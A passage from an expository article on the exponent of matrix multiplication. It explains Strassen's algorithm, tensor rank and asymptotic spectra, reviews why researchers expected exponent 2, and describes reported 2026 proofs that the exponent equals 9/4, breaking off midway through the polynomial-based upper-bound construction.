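# The matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4: the refuted exponent-two conjecture, the group-theoretic approach and the barrier results

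## What the exponent of matrix multiplication measures

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, measures how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows with n. It is the smallest number such that, for every ε > 0, some algorithm multiplies them in O(n^(ω+ε)) operations, where the O allows for any constant factor. The same exponent applies to solving systems of linear equations, inverting a matrix and computing a determinant. For decades most researchers expected ω to be 2. OpenAI proved in October 2026 that ω is at most 9/4, and proved in manuscripts of 24 November that it is at least 9/4. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) credits those manuscripts with showing that ω = 9/4 over every field, including the real numbers, the complex numbers and the integers modulo a prime.

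The exponent ω lies between 2 and 3. Each of the n² entries of the product AB is a sum of n terms, computed from a row of A and a column of B, so the textbook method uses n³ multiplications and ω is at most 3. Any algorithm needs at least n² steps to write down the entries, so ω is at least 2. The definition includes ε because there may be no single algorithm that achieves ω, only an infinite sequence of algorithms whose exponents approach it.

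When n doubles, the textbook method needs 2³ = 8 times as many arithmetic operations. If ω were 2, the factor would be about 4, which is the least possible because a matrix of twice the width has four times the entries. The true factor is 2^(9/4), about 4.76. ω doesn't predict which program runs fastest on a given machine at a given size, because it ignores constant factors, which can be enormous.

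### Seven products in place of eight

For 2×2 matrices the textbook method takes eight multiplications. In "Gaussian elimination is not optimal" (1969), the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough:

- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The top row of the product has entries m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ and m₃ + m₅, and the bottom row has entries m₂ + m₄ and m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. For instance, expanding m₃ + m₅ gives a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the correct top-right entry.

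The method saves one multiplication out of eight but uses 18 additions and subtractions, so its gain comes from recursion. In all seven products the factor from A stands to the left of the factor from B, so the identities don't rely on xy = yx and remain true when the entries are themselves matrices. Two n×n matrices can therefore be split into four blocks each, which turns one product of size n into seven products of size n/2. Splitting again gives 49 products of size n/4. After log₂ n rounds only single numbers remain, and there are 7^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ 7) multiplications of them, about n^2.81. For n = 1024 that is about 282 million, compared with 1.07 billion for the textbook method.

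The additions do not raise the exponent. With each round the number of subproblems rises sevenfold while the area of a block shrinks fourfold, so the number of scalar additions grows by a factor of 7/4 per round, more slowly than the number of products. Their total stays within a constant factor of n^(log₂ 7). An extra addition in the 2×2 scheme would change only that constant, whereas an eighth multiplication would return the exponent to 3. The theory of ω therefore counts only multiplications.

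The same recursion works for any starting size. A scheme that multiplies q×q matrices with r products, without swapping the order of factors, gives ω ≤ log r / log q. Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that six products are not enough for 2×2 matrices, so a better exponent has to come from larger matrices. The number of possible schemes for these soon becomes too large to search by hand, and researchers needed a way to reason about schemes without writing them out.

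### Tensors and reductions between them

Matrix multiplication is a bilinear problem, which means that every output is a sum of terms of the form constant × aᵢbⱼ, where aᵢ is a number from the first input and bⱼ is a number from the second. The tensor of such a problem is a three-dimensional array whose (i, j, k) entry is the coefficient of aᵢbⱼ in the k-th output. The array has three sides, called legs, one for each input and one for the output. For example, multiplying a₀ + a₁t by b₀ + b₁t gives the outputs a₀b₀, a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ and a₁b₁, so the tensor is a 2×2×3 array with four ones and eight zeros.

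The tensor of multiplying an n×m matrix by an m×p matrix is written ⟨n,m,p⟩. For example, ⟨2,1,1⟩ is the product of a column of two numbers and a single number, with outputs a₁b and a₂b. Similarly, ⟨1,1,2⟩ is the product of a single number and a row of two, and ⟨1,2,1⟩ is the inner product a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. The unit tensor ⟨r⟩ represents r independent scalar multiplications, a₁b₁ up to aᵣbᵣ, each with its own output. As an array, it is an r×r×r cube with ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The theory uses these scalar multiplications as its unit of counting.

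A tensor S is a restriction of a tensor T, written S ≤ T, when linear maps on the three sides of T produce S. A routine for T can then be used to compute S by taking linear combinations of the inputs beforehand and of the outputs afterwards. Strassen's algorithm is the restriction ⟨2,2,2⟩ ≤ ⟨7⟩. The rank of T is the least r such that T ≤ ⟨r⟩, which is the number of multiplications needed to compute T. The polynomial product above has rank 3, although it contains four terms. The products a₀b₀, a₁b₁ and (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁) suffice, because subtracting the first two from the third leaves the middle coefficient.

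Subrank reverses the comparison: the subrank of T is the largest r with ⟨r⟩ ≤ T, which is the largest number of independent multiplications that a routine for T can perform. The tensor ⟨2,1,1⟩ has rank 2 but subrank 1, because a₁b and a₂b share the factor b and no linear preparation turns them into two independent products.

Approximation can reduce the number of multiplications needed. For example, computing the product of a₀ + a₁t and b₀ + b₁t without its t² term means finding a₀b₀ and a₀b₁ + a₁b₀. This problem is known, after relabelling, as the W tensor, and computing it exactly takes three multiplications. Two are enough to approximate it. Subtracting a₀b₀ from (a₀ + εa₁)(b₀ + εb₁) and dividing by ε gives a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + εa₁b₁, and the error term εa₁b₁ vanishes with ε. Such an approximate reduction is called a degeneration, and the border rank of T is the least r for which T is a degeneration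 of ⟨r⟩. Formally, a degeneration uses matrices whose entries are polynomials in ε to turn the starting tensor into ε^q times the target plus terms with higher powers of ε. Here ε is a symbol rather than a small number, so the definition works even in arithmetic modulo 2, where no number is small.

Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, work out a larger case that goes back to Strassen. The inputs are a₁, …, a_q and b₀, …, b_q, and the task is to compute each aᵢb₀ and the inner product a₁b₁ + … + a_qb_q. Computing these directly takes 2q multiplications, but q + 1 are enough to approximate them. The q + 1 products are aᵢ(b₀ + εbᵢ) for each i, and (a₁ + … + a_q)b₀. Each aᵢ(b₀ + εbᵢ) equals aᵢb₀ up to a small error, and subtracting (a₁ + … + a_q)b₀ from the sum of all q of them leaves exactly ε times the inner product. With q = 3, four multiplications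 replace six, and for large q the saving approaches one half.

The direct sum S ⊕ T of two tensors represents solving both problems on separate variables, so ⟨1⟩ ⊕ ⟨1⟩ = ⟨2⟩. The product S ⊗ T nests one problem inside the other, as the recursion for matrices does, and multiplying matrices block by block gives ⟨n,m,p⟩ ⊗ ⟨n′,m′,p′⟩ = ⟨nn′,mm′,pp′⟩. For example, ⟨2,2,2⟩ is the product of ⟨2,1,1⟩, ⟨1,2,1⟩ and ⟨1,1,2⟩. Each of these three problems needs two multiplications, but their product needs only seven rather than eight.

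### The cost per copy

*Asymptotic Spectra*, Wigderson and Zuiddam's survey of Strassen's theory, builds the subject around the difference between the number of operations needed to do a task once and the number needed per task when many are done together. Its example is multiplying a vector x by a fixed n×n matrix A. For most matrices A, computing Ax takes n² operations, up to a logarithmic factor. But n different vectors can be set side by side to form a matrix, and a single matrix product then handles them all. With ω = 9/4, this takes roughly n^(5/4) operations per vector.

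Asymptotic rank applies this idea to tensors. The asymptotic rank of a tensor T is the limit, as N grows, of the N-th root of the rank of the product of N copies of T. For ⟨2,2,2⟩, this product is the tensor for multiplying matrices of size 2^N. Its rank is about 2^(Nω) by the definition of ω, so the asymptotic rank of ⟨2,2,2⟩ is 2^ω. The asymptotic rank of a single 4×4×4 array with eight ones in it therefore determines ω. Strassen's scheme shows that this number is at most 7. Its true value is 2^(9/4), or about 4.76, which is the factor given above for the growth in the number of operations when n doubles.

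Taking many copies also removes the difference between exact and approximate reductions. An approximate scheme can be made exact by treating it as a polynomial in ε and extracting the relevant coefficient. The degree of that polynomial grows in proportion to N, so the extra work is a fixed power of N, whose N-th root tends to 1. *The edge of the asymptotic spectrum of tensors* (2026) presents Strassen's general result that degeneration, though a looser relation than restriction between single tensors, coincides with it asymptotically. Border rank is therefore as good as rank for bounding ω, and usually easier to keep small.

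Asymptotic subrank is the corresponding limit for subrank, the number of independent multiplications per copy that many copies of T can yield. For ⟨2,2,2⟩ it is 4. It cannot be larger because the tensor for n×n matrices has only n² coordinates on each side, which allows at most n² independent products. Strassen showed in 1987 how to get nearly that many. Matrix multiplication adds each term aᵢⱼbⱼₖ to the output in position (i, k). Let i, j and k run over −h, …, h, with n = 2h + 1, and scale the coordinates on the three sides by ε to the powers i² + 2ij, j² + 2jk and k² + 2ki. These exponents add up to (i + j + k)², so as ε goes to 0 only the terms with i + j + k = 0 remain. In those terms any two indices determine the third, so no two terms share a coordinate on any side. They therefore form a unit tensor of size (3n² + 1)/4. The factor 3/4 disappears in the limit of the N-th root, which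 gives 4.

| Tensor | Problem | Rank | Asymptotic rank | Asymptotic subrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨r⟩ | r separate multiplications | r | r | r |
| ⟨2,1,1⟩ | two numbers times one number | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| W | product of linear polynomials without the t² term | 3 | 2 | 3·2^(−2/3) ≈ 1.89 |
| ⟨2,2,2⟩ | product of 2×2 matrices | 7 | 2^ω = 2^(9/4) ≈ 4.76 | 4 |

The value 1.89 for W, which Strassen computed in 1991, shows that asymptotic quantities need not be whole numbers. Vrana and Zuiddam (2026) point out in *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* that the asymptotic rank of a product of tensors can differ from the product of their asymptotic ranks, as the table also shows. The three small factors of ⟨2,2,2⟩ each have asymptotic rank 2, but the asymptotic rank of their product is far below 8. Each factor has asymptotic subrank 1, while their product has asymptotic subrank 4. One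 therefore cannot compute either quantity for a product from the factors' values alone.

### Spectral points and duality

Between 1986 and 1991 Strassen developed a theory of quantities that do respect the pieces. A spectral point φ assigns a nonnegative number to every tensor in such a way that

- φ(S ⊕ T) = φ(S) + φ(T),
- φ(S ⊗ T) = φ(S)φ(T),
- φ(S) ≤ φ(T) whenever S is a restriction of T, and
- φ(⟨r⟩) = r.

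*Asymptotic Rank Speedup Theorems, Revisited* (2026) lists the same four rules and notes that degeneration may replace restriction in the third. The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is the set of all spectral points.

The simplest examples are the three flattening ranks, one for each side of the array. The flattening rank for a given side is the rank of the matrix formed by rearranging the array's entries, with a row for each coordinate on that side and a column for each pair of coordinates on the other two. Each flattening rank obeys all four rules.

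The value φ(T) that a spectral point φ gives a tensor T never exceeds the asymptotic rank of T. If R is the rank of the N-fold product of T, then φ(T)^N ≤ φ(⟨R⟩) = R, and taking N-th roots gives the claim. The converse is more surprising and comes from Strassen's duality theorem, which says that many copies of S reduce to almost equally many copies of T exactly when φ(S) ≤ φ(T) for every spectral point φ. The asymptotic rank of a tensor is therefore the largest value any spectral point gives it, and for tensors such as ⟨2,2,2⟩ the asymptotic subrank is the smallest. Wigderson and Zuiddam compare this to duality in linear programming, where the minimum in one optimisation problem equals the maximum in another. Here the search for the most efficient algorithm, a minimum over all possible schemes, becomes a maximum over the asymptotic spectrum.

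Under the theorem, an upper bound on ω requires a bound on φ(⟨2,2,2⟩) for every spectral point φ, including those that nobody has constructed. An explicit algorithm provides this automatically, since ⟨2,2,2⟩ ≤ ⟨7⟩ implies φ(⟨2,2,2⟩) ≤ 7 for every φ. One can also prove an inequality for an arbitrary φ directly from the four rules and a few reductions between tensors. Duality then guarantees that matching algorithms exist, although no one has written them down. A lower bound needs only one spectral point. If some φ gives ⟨2,2,2⟩ the value 2^(9/4), then no algorithm has an exponent below 9/4.

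In 1981 Arnold Schönhage published a proof that if r multiplications suffice to compute several unrelated matrix products together, of sizes n₁, …, n_s, then n₁^ω + … + n_s^ω ≤ r. His proof is an intricate asymptotic analysis, but duality gives a much shorter one. The spectral point that gives ⟨2,2,2⟩ its largest value, 2^ω, gives ⟨n,n,n⟩ the value n^ω. Applying it to both sides of the reduction yields the inequality.

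Strassen also showed that the values ⟨2,2,2⟩ can take fill the whole interval from 4 to 2^ω. Wigderson and Zuiddam observe that this ruled out one conceivable way to prove a lower bound on ω. If the set of values had a gap, it would contain at least two points, and ω would have to exceed 2. Vrana and Zuiddam have since shown that the set of values has no gaps for any tensor over the complex numbers.

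### Three prices that add up to ω

A spectral point φ is multiplicative, so its value on ⟨2,2,2⟩ is the product of its values on the three small factors of ⟨2,2,2⟩. Zhou calls log₂ φ(T) the price of T, so the price of ⟨2,2,2⟩ is the sum of the prices of those factors.

Each small factor amounts to one bit that two sides share. A term aᵢⱼbⱼₖ of a matrix product carries three indices. The index j occurs in both inputs, so sides 1 and 2 have it in common; sides 2 and 3 have k in common, since it occurs in the second input and in the output, and i connects sides 3 and 1. When an index takes two values, it is a bit. Every spectral point φ therefore comes with three prices:

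- P₁₂ = log₂ φ(⟨1,2,1⟩), for a bit that the two inputs share,
- P₂₃ = log₂ φ(⟨1,1,2⟩), for a bit that the second input and the output share,
- P₃₁ = log₂ φ(⟨2,1,1⟩), for a bit that the output and the first input share.

The exponents P₁₂, P₂₃ and P₃₁ of a spectral point φ determine its value on every matrix multiplication tensor, square or not, by the formula φ(⟨n,m,p⟩) = n^P₃₁ · m^P₁₂ · p^P₂₃, which Amanov and colleagues recall from Strassen. By duality, ω is the largest value of P₁₂ + P₂₃ + P₃₁ over all spectral points.

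Under the rules, none of P₁₂, P₂₃ and P₃₁ is negative, because every nonzero tensor can perform at least one multiplication, and none exceeds 1, because two multiplications are enough for each of the small tensors. Like distances between the three sides, they also satisfy the triangle inequality P₁₂ ≤ P₂₃ + P₃₁. This holds because ⟨1,2,1⟩, the inner product of two vectors of length two, is a restriction of ⟨2,1,2⟩, their outer product. The outer product has the outputs a₁b₁, a₁b₂, a₂b₁ and a₂b₂, and adding the first to the last gives the inner product. The asymptotic subrank of ⟨2,2,2⟩ is 4, so P₁₂ + P₂₃ + P₃₁ is always at least 2.

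If these were the only constraints, all three values could equal 1 and ω would be 3. Strassen's seven-product algorithm limits their sum to at most 2.81 for every spectral point, and each later improvement in the upper bound on ω lowered this limit.

The previously known spectral points all give P₁₂ + P₂₃ + P₃₁ = 2, the bottom of the range. The flattening rank for side 1 gives P₁₂ = P₃₁ = 1 and P₂₃ = 0, because ⟨1,1,2⟩ has a single coordinate on side 1 and flattens to a matrix with one row. By symmetry, the other two flattening ranks also total 2. More elaborate constructions, Strassen's support functionals and the quantum functionals of Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam, distribute the total more evenly without raising it. They take weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ that add up to 1 and set P₁₂ = θ₁ + θ₂, and similarly for the other pairs. Each weight is counted twice, so the total is always 2. Three weeks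 before OpenAI's November manuscripts, Vrana and Zuiddam noted that ω would equal 2 if there were no spectral points beyond those constructed so far. The spectral point behind the lower bound of 9/4 is not one of these, and it gives P₁₂ = P₂₃ = P₃₁ = 3/4, for a total of 9/4.

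## Why most researchers expected exponent 2

Before November 2026 nobody had proved that ω exceeds 2, either by constructing a spectral point whose three exponents add up to more than 2 or in any other way. Most researchers believed that ω = 2. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" in it over the decades. The entry *Matrix Multiplication* in an online catalogue of open problems, last checked on 10 August 2026, still lists ω = 2 as "the running conjecture". Researchers had no proof, but based their belief on the steadily falling upper bound on ω, precedents from neighbouring problems, several conjectures that each implied ω = 2, and a feeling about what such a number ought to be.

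### A record that kept falling

William Gasarch lists the main upper bounds in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The list below adds some intermediate records and each bound's distance from the true value.

| Year | Authors | Upper bound on ω | Distance above 9/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 | 0.557 |
| 1978 | Pan | 2.796 | 0.546 |
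| 1979 | Bini, Capovani, Lotti and Romani | 2.780 | 0.530 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | 0.272 |
| 1981 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.496 | 0.246 |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 | 0.229 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 | 0.125 |
| 2010 | Stothers | 2.3737 | 0.124 |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.372873 | 0.123 |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.3728639 | 0.123 |
| 2020 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2.3728596 | 0.123 |
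| 2023 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.371866 | 0.122 |
| 2024 | Vassilevska Williams, Xu, Xu and Zhou | 2.371552 | 0.122 |
| 2025 | Alman, Duan, Vassilevska Williams, Xu, Xu and Zhou | 2.371339 | 0.121 |
| August 2026 | Google DeepMind, with its AI system AlphaEvolve | 2.371177 | 0.121 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI (complex numbers) | 2.258 | 0.008 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI (complex numbers) | 2.25 | 0 |

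In 1990 it was reasonable to expect the upper bound on the exponent to keep falling. It had dropped by more than 0.4 in 21 years, and researchers had overcome supposed obstacles before. Lipton and Regan (2018), in *Limits On Matrix Multiplication*, recall a time when many people thought 2.5 might be a barrier, until Coppersmith and Winograd got just below it. This record was evidence that people kept finding better algorithms, but while the bounds were still well above 9/4, it was not evidence of whether they would have to stop there or could reach 2.

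In the 36 years after 1990, the upper bound on the exponent fell by only 0.0043, about 3 per cent of the remaining distance to 9/4. Lipton and Regan thought there might be a reason for the stall, and asked whether the true exponent could be above 2. As a joke, they fitted a quadratic curve to the records since 1968, which reached its minimum of 2.3357 in 2004. A reader of their post tried an exponential instead and got 2.312.

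The stall was hardly evidence against exponent 2, because the researchers had all been using the same method. *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2024) points out that every bound since 1986 had come from the laser method, Strassen's technique for extracting large matrix products from powers of an easily computed starting tensor. In 2015 Le Gall and two collaborators proved that the method cannot get below 2.3078 with the starting tensors then in use, a limit that Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* describes. This theorem holds whatever ω is, so the records would have stalled in the same place even if ω had been 2.

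For that reason it is hard to agree with Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, that the new value would explain why the record stayed near 2.37 for decades. The record was still 0.12 above the true value, and OpenAI closed that gap within weeks by starting from a different idea. Those who inferred from the stall that ω was above 2 were right, but the stall was not good evidence for it.

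### Precedents from neighbouring problems

The textbook method for multiplying two polynomials with n coefficients each takes n² multiplications. But the product has only 2n − 1 coefficients, so its values at 2n − 1 points determine it. If the field has enough elements, one can evaluate both polynomials at those points, multiply the two values at each point and recover the coefficients of the product, which takes 2n − 1 multiplications. The fast Fourier transform, a method from the 1960s, also speeds up the evaluation and recovery, so the whole computation takes on the order of n log n operations. The exponent drops from 2 to 1, the least possible, because writing down the answer already takes about n steps.

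Integer multiplication follows the same pattern. Schönhage and Strassen conjectured in 1971 that n log n bit operations are enough to multiply two n-digit binary numbers, and David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven proved it in 2019. For both polynomials and integers, the extra work in the textbook method turned out to be avoidable, apart from a logarithmic factor. The equivalent for matrices would be to lower the exponent from 3 to 2. In 2003, Henry Cohn and Chris Umans modelled their group-theoretic approach to matrix multiplication directly on the use of the Fourier transform to multiply polynomials.

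The precedents still hold, in a stronger form than expected. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for multiplying integers that is slightly faster than n log n. In November it showed that the Fourier transform of N numbers takes N(log N)^(1/2+o(1)) linear operations, where o(1) tends to 0. The exponent is still 1 in both cases, but researchers were wrong to infer from these problems that matrix multiplication has exponent 2.

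One difference between polynomial and matrix multiplication was always visible. Evaluation at points turns a polynomial product into separate multiplications of numbers, which commute. Matrices do not commute, so no change of coordinates can turn an n×n matrix product into n² separate multiplications, and the 2×2 case needs more than four. Anyone who believed in exponent 2 had to suppose that this obstruction weakens as the matrices grow, until it increases the number of multiplications by a factor smaller than any fixed power of n. Strassen's algorithm and its successors showed that it does weaken to some extent, but we now know that a factor of n^(1/4) always remains.

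### Conjectures and beauty

By 2005, several unproved statements about groups and finite sets, most of them due to Cohn, Umans and their collaborators, were known to imply ω = 2. Strassen's asymptotic rank conjecture, about tensors in general, would have implied it too. Any one of these would have been enough, so they looked like separate chances for ω to be 2. When a reader saw "no natural reason" for any value other than 2, Lipton and Regan replied in 2018 that they might have agreed after the work of Cohn and Umans.

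This was weak evidence, because the conjectures themselves had little support, mostly that nobody had found a counterexample. Noga Alon, Amir Shpilka and Umans had also shown that several of them contradict versions of the sunflower conjecture, a statement by Paul Erdős and Richard Rado about patterns in families of sets that many combinatorialists believed. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved the Erdős–Rado conjecture on 24 November 2026. The lower bound on ω came out the same day and refutes every conjecture that implied exponent 2.

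Umans also acknowledged an aesthetic motive in Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021). He said "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful" after remarking that scientific and wishful thinking are hard to tell apart.

Preferring simple numbers was a reason to reject 2.371177 as the true exponent, but not to choose 9/4 over 2, and if anything it favoured 2. Gasarch, writing in October 2026, thought 2.371177 too ugly to be the true exponent and 2.25 "pretty" enough to be optimal, and he was right about both. But n log n is also a pretty running time for multiplying integers, and it is not optimal. Another of his examples is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of points. From 1976 the best fast algorithm for its metric version guaranteed a trip at most 3/2 times as long as the shortest. Some people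 expected 3/2 to be the limit, until Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered the ratio by 1/10³⁶ in 2020.

### Lower bounds that stayed at a multiple of n²

The evidence for an exponent above 2 was weaker still. Every unrestricted lower bound proved before November 2026 grew only as a constant times n². Markus Bläser showed in 1999 that the rank of ⟨n,n,n⟩, the number of multiplications needed for n×n matrices, is at least about 5/2 n². Joseph Landsberg later raised this to 3n² minus a term that grows more slowly than n². For border rank, which allows approximate schemes, the best bound that Alman and Vassilevska Williams list is 2n² − log₂ n − 1, by Landsberg and Mateusz Michałek. Ran Raz proved a lower bound of n² log n, but only for circuits over the complex numbers that use constants of bounded size.

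Constant factors don't affect ω. The exponent would be 2 if matrix multiplication took 3n² operations, 300n², or even n² log n, because log n grows more slowly than any positive power of n. An upper bound for a small size carries over to large sizes by recursion, as Strassen's seven products do, but a lower bound doesn't, because a product of many copies can take fewer multiplications per copy than a single one. Winograd's theorem that 2×2 matrices need seven multiplications was therefore compatible with ω = 2.

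Like the earlier results, ω = 9/4 can be stated as a bound on the number of products. A scheme that multiplies n×n matrices with r products gives ω ≤ log r / log n, so r must be at least n^(9/4) for every n. This bound is weak for small matrices. For n = 2 it gives only 5, while the true minimum is 7, and it exceeds 3n² only when n > 81. At n = 10,000 it equals 10n², and its ratio to n² grows without limit.

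The form of argument behind most bounds on border rank explains why the older techniques never got past a fixed multiple. The argument converts an m×m×m array T into an ordinary matrix by a fixed linear rule that turns the array of any single multiplication into a matrix of rank at most p. If r multiplications are enough for T, the converted matrix is a sum of r such matrices, so its rank is at most rp. So r is at least the rank of the converted matrix divided by p.

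In the simplest case the rule is a flattening, so p is 1, the matrix has m rows, and the bound can't exceed m. More elaborate rules produce larger matrices, but p grows too. Klim Efremenko, Ankit Garg, Rafael Oliveira and Avi Wigderson proved in *Barriers for Rank Methods in Arithmetic Complexity* (2018) that no rule of this kind can give a bound above 8m for any three-dimensional array. The array for n×n matrices has side m = n², so these methods can't give a bound above 8n².

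The substitution method fixes some of the inputs so that a multiplication becomes trivial, and counts how often this can be done. Each step uses up an input, and there are only 2n² inputs, so this count also can't exceed a small multiple of n².

These rank methods can't prove that any m×m×m array needs more than 8m multiplications. Yet almost every such array needs at least about m²/3, because it has m³ entries to choose freely, while a scheme with r multiplications has only about 3mr adjustable coefficients. So the lack of a proof that ω > 2 was to be expected whether or not it was true.

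### Those who doubted it

Some people had doubted exponent 2 all along, including Strassen. Vassilevska Williams told Quanta Magazine that she once asked him whether he thought it could be reached, and he answered "no, no, no, no, no". The anecdote doesn't include his reasons. His answer is odd because he proposed the asymptotic rank conjecture, which implies that ω is 2.

Aaronson doubted that ω = 2 because nobody had a strong argument for it, a reason that has held up better than most. He had no strong argument that ω was above 2 either, so the result vindicates only his doubt. In 2018 Lipton and Regan left open that ω might be an unfamiliar constant, comparable to Euler's, rather than a round number. They were right to take a value above 2 seriously, though ω turned out to be a simple fraction.

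Theorems also showed that particular methods could never reach 2, but specialists did not generally treat these as evidence about ω. Umans told Quanta in 2021 that the laser method and its relatives were unlikely to produce a leap to exponent two, though he still hoped to reach it by other means. In 2024 Renfei Zhou, who helped set the 2023 and 2024 records, described the aim as finding out how close to 2 one can get and whether 2 can be achieved at all.

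### After the proof

OpenAI published the upper bound of 9/4 on the night of 6 October 2026, in a release of 722 mathematical manuscripts. The next day, Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026), on the Computational Complexity blog he writes with Gasarch, that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. At that point 9/4 was only a much better upper bound. Gasarch wrote on 25 October that he would start to think it was optimal if nobody improved on it within 23 days.

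The lower bound appeared 30 days after Gasarch wrote that, and it surprised specialists more than the value of the exponent did. He had expected either a further improvement or a long period without one that would gradually persuade him. "It never occurred to me", he wrote in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), that anyone would prove 2.25 optimal. He compared this to trisecting an angle with ruler and compass, which people knew was impossible long before they had any idea how to prove it. The comparison fits the lack of proof methods better than it fits the beliefs, because most complexity theorists, unlike the geometers, had settled on the wrong answer.

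Aaronson said he was shocked to learn the exponent's value at all, and to find that it is rational. He was more shocked that anyone could prove a lower bound above 2, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

The exponent could still be 2 for Boolean circuits. The theorem is about arithmetic circuits, which add, subtract, multiply and divide elements of a field and must produce the matrix product as a formal identity. A Boolean circuit works on individual bits and only has to give the right output for every input, so it could in principle use shortcuts that the theorem doesn't cover. Gasarch reports that informed opinion favors 9/4 for Boolean circuits too, but doesn't expect a proof for a long time.

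## The upper bound: multiplying matrices through polynomials

OpenAI lowered the upper bound on ω from 2.371177 to 9/4 in two manuscripts, *Complex Matrix Multiplication Below 2.258 and Rectangular Bounds*, dated 24 September 2026, and *An Upper Bound of 9/4 for the Matrix Multiplication Exponent*, dated 2 October. OpenAI started from identities for multiplying polynomials rather than from the starting tensors of the laser method. According to *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), the proof of 9/4 takes 13 pages and gives no algorithm. Two computer scientists soon published explicit algorithms, Shpilka (2026) on 27 October in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* and Pass (2026) three days later in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*.

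### Two facts about polynomials

The length of a polynomial is its number of coefficients. Long polynomials can be multiplied efficiently, because interpolation needs only a + b − 1 multiplications for lengths a and b.

At the other extreme, a polynomial of length 1 is a number. Multiplying it by a polynomial of length b multiplies each of b coefficients by that number, which is the matrix multiplication tensor ⟨1,1,b⟩. Every other matrix multiplication tensor is a product of tensors of this kind with their sides permuted.

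A matrix product is thus a polynomial product in which the polynomials have length 1 and the coefficients are large matrices. OpenAI found a way to exchange matrix size for polynomial length. The exchange can be repeated until the matrices are small and the polynomials are long, and the polynomials can then be multiplied efficiently by interpolation. The resulting exponent depends on how much longer the polynomials must become for a given reduction in matrix size.

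### Three products from one

The basic step computes three products that share the left factor A = a₀ + a₁z. The right factors are B = b₀ + b₁z, D = d₀ + d₁z and Q = q₀ + q₁z + q₂z². The step computes AB and AD completely, but only the two middle coefficients of AQ, a₀q₁ + a₁q₀ and a₀q₂ + a₁q₁. Computed separately, the three take three multiplications each, nine in total.

Now put all three right-hand polynomials into a single one of length 7, E = B + εz²Q + z⁵D, where ε is a formal parameter as in a degeneration. The product AE has these coefficients:

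| Power of z | Coefficient of AE |
|---|---|
| 0 | a₀b₀ |
| 1 | a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ |
| 2 | a₁b₁ + εa₀q₀ |
| 3 | ε(a₀q₁ + a₁q₀) |
| 4 | ε(a₀q₂ + a₁q₁) |
| 5 | a₀d₀ + εa₁q₂ |
| 6 | a₀d₁ + a₁d₀ |
| 7 | a₁d₁ |

The product AB ends at position 2 and AD starts at position 5, so positions 3 and 4 contain only terms from AQ, and dividing them by ε gives the middle coefficients of AQ exactly. The two outer coefficients of AQ overlap with AB and AD, but they are multiplied by ε there, so they vanish as ε tends to 0. Since AE has eight coefficients, eight multiplications are enough to compute what would otherwise take nine.

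For general lengths a and b, the polynomial Q has length a + b − 1, and one keeps the b coefficients of AQ to which all a coefficients of A contribute. Pass calls this a middle product, and calls an ordinary product with all its coefficients a full product. A middle product is a full product with the right input and the output exchanged. Exchanging sides of a tensor doesn't change how many multiplications it needs, so both products take a + b − 1. The three-for-one step therefore replaces 3(a + b − 1) multiplications with 2a + 3b − 2, which saves a − 1.

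However, E has length a + 3b − 1, more than three times the length of B, and this growth cancels most of the gain when the step is repeated. Pass therefore spreads the same trick over c products, each only slightly longer than the originals.

### A chain with a gap in it

Let A have length a, and let B₁, …, B_(c+1) be polynomials of length b. Pass multiplies A by the c differences Eⱼ = Bⱼ − zBⱼ₊₁, which have length b + 1. Shifting the j-th result by j − 1 places and adding everything up gives a telescoping sum:

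(AB₁ − zAB₂) + (zAB₂ − z²AB₃) + … + (z^(c−1)AB_c − z^c AB_(c+1)) = AB₁ − z^c AB_(c+1)

If c is large enough that the last term starts after the first a + b − 1 coefficients, those coefficients are the coefficients of AB₁. Subtracting AE₁ from AB₁ then leaves zAB₂, subtracting AE₂ from AB₂ leaves zAB₃, and so on. So c multiplications by A give c + 1 products.

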